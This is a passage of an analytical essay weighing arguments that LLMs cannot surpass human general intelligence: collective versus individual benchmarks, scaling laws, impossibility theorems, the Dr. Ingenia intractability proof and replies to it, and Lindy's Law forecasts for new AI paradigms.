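### Forms of intelligence beyond the human

Herrmann-Pillath grants that AI might achieve "different forms of intelligence beyond human intelligence". "Beyond" could mean above human intelligence, in which case he has given up the claim he began with, or outside it, which leaves open whether such an intelligence would outperform people.

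*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists human mental processes as a basis for testing AI, says that some of them probably won't matter for machines and that machines will probably have others that people lack. Such a system might be far better than people at most things and worse at a few, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as surpassing them.

Requiring a language model to outperform people at everything would be too strict a test of whether it surpasses them in general intelligence. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later from memory. Hardly anyone could do that, but nobody doubts that people surpass the nutcracker in general intelligence.

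### One person or all of humanity

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" intelligence has no fixed meaning, because people differ in upbringing, education and the tools they can use. It adds that human competence is itself suited to a narrow range of tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose one well-educated adult as their standard and explicitly ruled out the combined knowledge of all such adults. Matching the best expert in every field would be far harder, and no person has ever done it. Matching humanity as a whole would be harder still, since that includes the knowledge of the technician, the guitarist and every chemist with an unpublished notebook.

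Herrmann-Pillath's argument is most convincing when AI is held to this last standard, which he seems to have in mind when he describes researchers' experience of failure as "widely distributed throughout society". One AI system lacks most of what society knows, but so does any one person. If people are judged as a group, it would be fairer to compare them with many AI systems that work in different places and share what they find. The result also depends on whether people may use AI. If they may, no system could ever surpass humanity, because humanity could do whatever its AI can do.

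The online essay *Limits to Learning* gives the best reasons to think of intelligence as a property of groups. It builds on Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) and argues that people have copied nearly everything clever they do. Educated Romans were as able as people today, yet they went for centuries without a zero. European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic where Inuit families lived, because they didn't know how to build igloos or hunt the local animals. The essay concludes that a human brain is no more general than a chimpanzee's, and that the difference is that children imitate far more and so learn what earlier generations found out.

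Some experiments fit this view. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from others. These results don't show that a chimpanzee who imitated better could learn algebra. The essay's claim that the individual difference is "small to none" is much stronger than the evidence supports.

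*Limits to Learning* then applies the point to machines. Researchers have found that an LLM's prediction error depends on its size and its data in a regular way. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) fitted it with

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If the data stay fixed while the network grows without limit, the middle term vanishes but the last one remains. The essay takes this as evidence that thinking harder can't replace seeing more, whatever the thinker is made of. It makes an exception for Go, where self-play removes the shortage of data. To test the reader's intuition, the essay asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or all the research papers of the next fifty years.

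The formula measures errors in predicting text, so it is only indirect evidence about intelligence. But if the essay is right that intelligence consists largely of knowledge, then a lack of knowledge is a lack of intelligence, which supports the missing premise. The essay's view also removes the supposed human advantage, because people depend on inherited knowledge too, and an LLM takes in more of it during pretraining than any child could. According to the essay, a machine can be more intelligent than a person, but a single system probably couldn't get far ahead of the culture around it. A large group of AI agents might develop a culture of their own.

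One reader replied that intelligence also includes how fast someone learns, and that some people are much better than others at copying ideas and putting them to new uses. The author answered that even John von Neumann, one of the quickest minds of the twentieth century, made only incremental advances and never thought of putting wheels on his suitcase. But von Neumann was one person with one lifetime. A system that could run thousands of experiments at once and share the results with all its copies would face the same limit in principle, but in practice it could collect data much faster.

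### Limits that apply to every computer

Some critics hope to avoid these uncertainties with a mathematical proof. Several theorems limit what LLMs can do, but most of them also limit every other intelligent system, including humans.

In 1996 David Wolpert proved one of the no-free-lunch theorems, which says that every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose the bottling line has jammed three mornings in a row. If every possible sequence of mornings is equally likely, half of those that start with three jams continue with a fourth, so a forecaster who expects another jam does no better than one who expects a smooth run. The theorem applies to the technician as much as to a neural network. Both do better in practice because mornings in a real dairy follow patterns.

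Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that every LLM must answer some questions wrongly. They number all the possible models $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all the possible inputs $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, then define the correct answers by a function $f$ with

$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Each model is therefore wrong about at least one input. The proof is sound, but its correct answers are defined only so that they differ from the models' answers, and they need not matter to anyone. Mohsin and colleagues themselves say that the result doesn't depend on how engineers design or train the network. It applies to every computer program, present or future. They also show that a model of limited size can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, and neither can a brain.

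Another of their results, which builds on Turing's halting problem, is that any program that tries to tell which programs will eventually stop will be wrong infinitely often. People do care about this problem, but there is no sign that they can do better. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which Turing machines (very simple imaginary computers) with five internal states eventually stop. Nobody has settled whether a six-state machine nicknamed Antihydra stops.

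A theorem can show that machines can't match human intelligence only if it restricts machines more than it restricts people. Those who deny that minds compute will say that these theorems do. Herrmann-Pillath denies that minds compute, as do Landgrebe and Smith, who write that the human mind is not a machine of any kind.

The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and later the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas argued that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, so her mind can't be following those rules. The usual reply is that she can see it only if she knows the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about whatever rules a human mind might follow.

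Even if the brain isn't a computer, it doesn't follow that people can solve problems that computers can't. A waterfall may not be a computer either, but we can't use one to find out whether Antihydra stops. The critic needs a problem that people can solve and no computer could, and nobody has found a widely accepted example.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds a similar gap in Landgrebe and Smith's book. Saying that something "cannot" be done may mean that nobody knows a method or that no method could exist. Turing proved that no method could exist for solving the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith make the same claim about modelling the brain, but they support it with the failures of "existing" mathematics and the opinions of famous physicists.

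Rapaport also doubts that AI needs a perfect model of anything. People get by in a complex world with partial models, and a self-driving car only has to cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. Since human intelligence covers a range, a system could fall within that range without copying any particular brain.

### A proof about learning from people

The most ambitious proof accepts for the sake of argument that thinking is computation. In it, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who can collect flawless examples of situations and of what people do in them. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program $A$, small enough to fit in the available memory, for which

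$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ is the set of things a person might do in situation $s$. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can do this in a practical amount of time, given the usual assumptions of computer science. They start from another problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. The problem is to decide, from a set of inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether a short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

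If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, that method would also solve Hirahara's problem. One could give it the labelled inputs, test the resulting program on new inputs, and check whether it did better than guessing. Since no fast solution to Hirahara's problem exists, Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI that engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", however human it seems.

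In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof begins with examples of human behaviour, but its step to Hirahara's problem works only if the method can learn from any source of examples. Human behaviour is much more orderly than an arbitrary source. For example, chess players obey the rules of chess, and speakers mostly obey grammar.

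Guerzhoy points out that the same proof, applied to photographs instead of human behaviour, would show that computers can't learn to recognise images, which they can. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proof does establish that some patterns are too hard for any method to learn, but computer scientists have known this since the 1980s.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. The proof would also have to cover methods whose design happens to suit the task, as the design of some networks suits images. Children learn to behave like people from far less evidence than Dr. Ingenia has, presumably because evolution gave them brains that suit the task. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that engineers can't find an equally good design.

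Even if the proof were repaired, it would not prove Herrmann-Pillath's opening claim, because the formula defines success as resembling people. Under it, a chess program that found a brilliant move no person would play would count as failing.

### What counts as a current approach

Herrmann-Pillath limits his conclusion to current approaches but never defines them, so he could dismiss any evidence against it. If an LLM-based system that learned on the job outperformed people, he could reply that it was no longer a current approach.

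A definition based on what existed when he published his essay would include images, tools, saved notes and reinforcement learning, since companies already sold systems that combined them. It is less clear whether it would include lasting changes to a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a small add-on to the network could provide long-term memory by continually adjusting weights, and it would be odd to call an LLM with one extra module radically different. Robots are even harder to classify, although engineers now train some of them with much the same methods.

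Another way to draw the line is by where a system's knowledge comes from. Herrmann-Pillath says that even a non-human form of intelligence would remain limited by "the way LLMs are trained using accessible data". On this reading, a system belongs to the current approach as long as it learns mainly from what people have recorded. This usefully picks out the feature that is supposed to cause the limit. Taken strictly, however, it reduces the claim to saying that a system that learns only from records can't learn what they leave out. That is almost true by definition, and it doesn't describe the leading systems, which also learn from their own attempts.

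A falsifiable claim that LLMs will fall short would have to name the parts of the system, the ability it will lack and a date. For example, someone might predict that no combination of a pretrained network, reinforcement learning, tools and saved notes will run a dairy's bottling hall by 2030 as well as a competent manager with three months' experience. That forecast is reasonable to debate, but it doesn't establish a limit in principle. People who expect LLMs to reach general intelligence should be equally precise, since they could otherwise call any successful system an LLM.

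### How long a new approach might take

Readers often take the claim that LLMs will fall short to mean that machines won't outperform people for a long time. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that this doesn't follow. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, supposes that general intelligence does require an advance as large as the transformer design of 2017. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a time $t$ will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, the chance of waiting more than another $x$ years is

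$$P(\text{wait} > x) = \frac{t}{t + x}.$$

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance that its successor arrives within nine more years. There is a 25% chance that it arrives within three, since the chance of a longer wait is $9/(9+3) = 0.75$. If the field needs something as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is an even chance that it arrives within sixteen years and a 25% chance that it arrives within about five. He notes that people who expect LLMs alone to succeed also predict roughly three to five years.

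Alexander answers two objections. The first is that discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. He replies that the number of researchers has also grown very fast, and he expects AI to speed up the work. The second is that a new idea might need years of development, as the transformer did before ChatGPT appeared. He replies that most of those years went into building larger models and computers, and that the computers now exist.

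The same formula also implies a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next advance as important as the transformer, and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. The result also depends on which landmarks he chooses, and the next big advance may not be the one the field needs. It might need two or three, or one that runs badly on today's chips.

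Alexander also expects little interruption to AI progress if LLMs stall. He argues that laboratories have no reason to gamble on other methods while larger LLMs keep improving, but have plenty of proposals ready to try once that stops. He therefore thinks the best forecast extends the present trend, whether or not LLMs continue it. LeCun's new company is some evidence that alternatives will be ready, but it is much less certain that one of them would work within months and then improve at the same rate.

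His argument works best against critics such as LeCun, who think machines need a better way to learn. It has no force against Landgrebe and Smith, who think no computer program will ever be enough. Herrmann-Pillath falls between them. He allows for a radically different approach, but if that approach had to reproduce the chemistry of a living body, the history of neural networks would be a poor guide to how long it would take.
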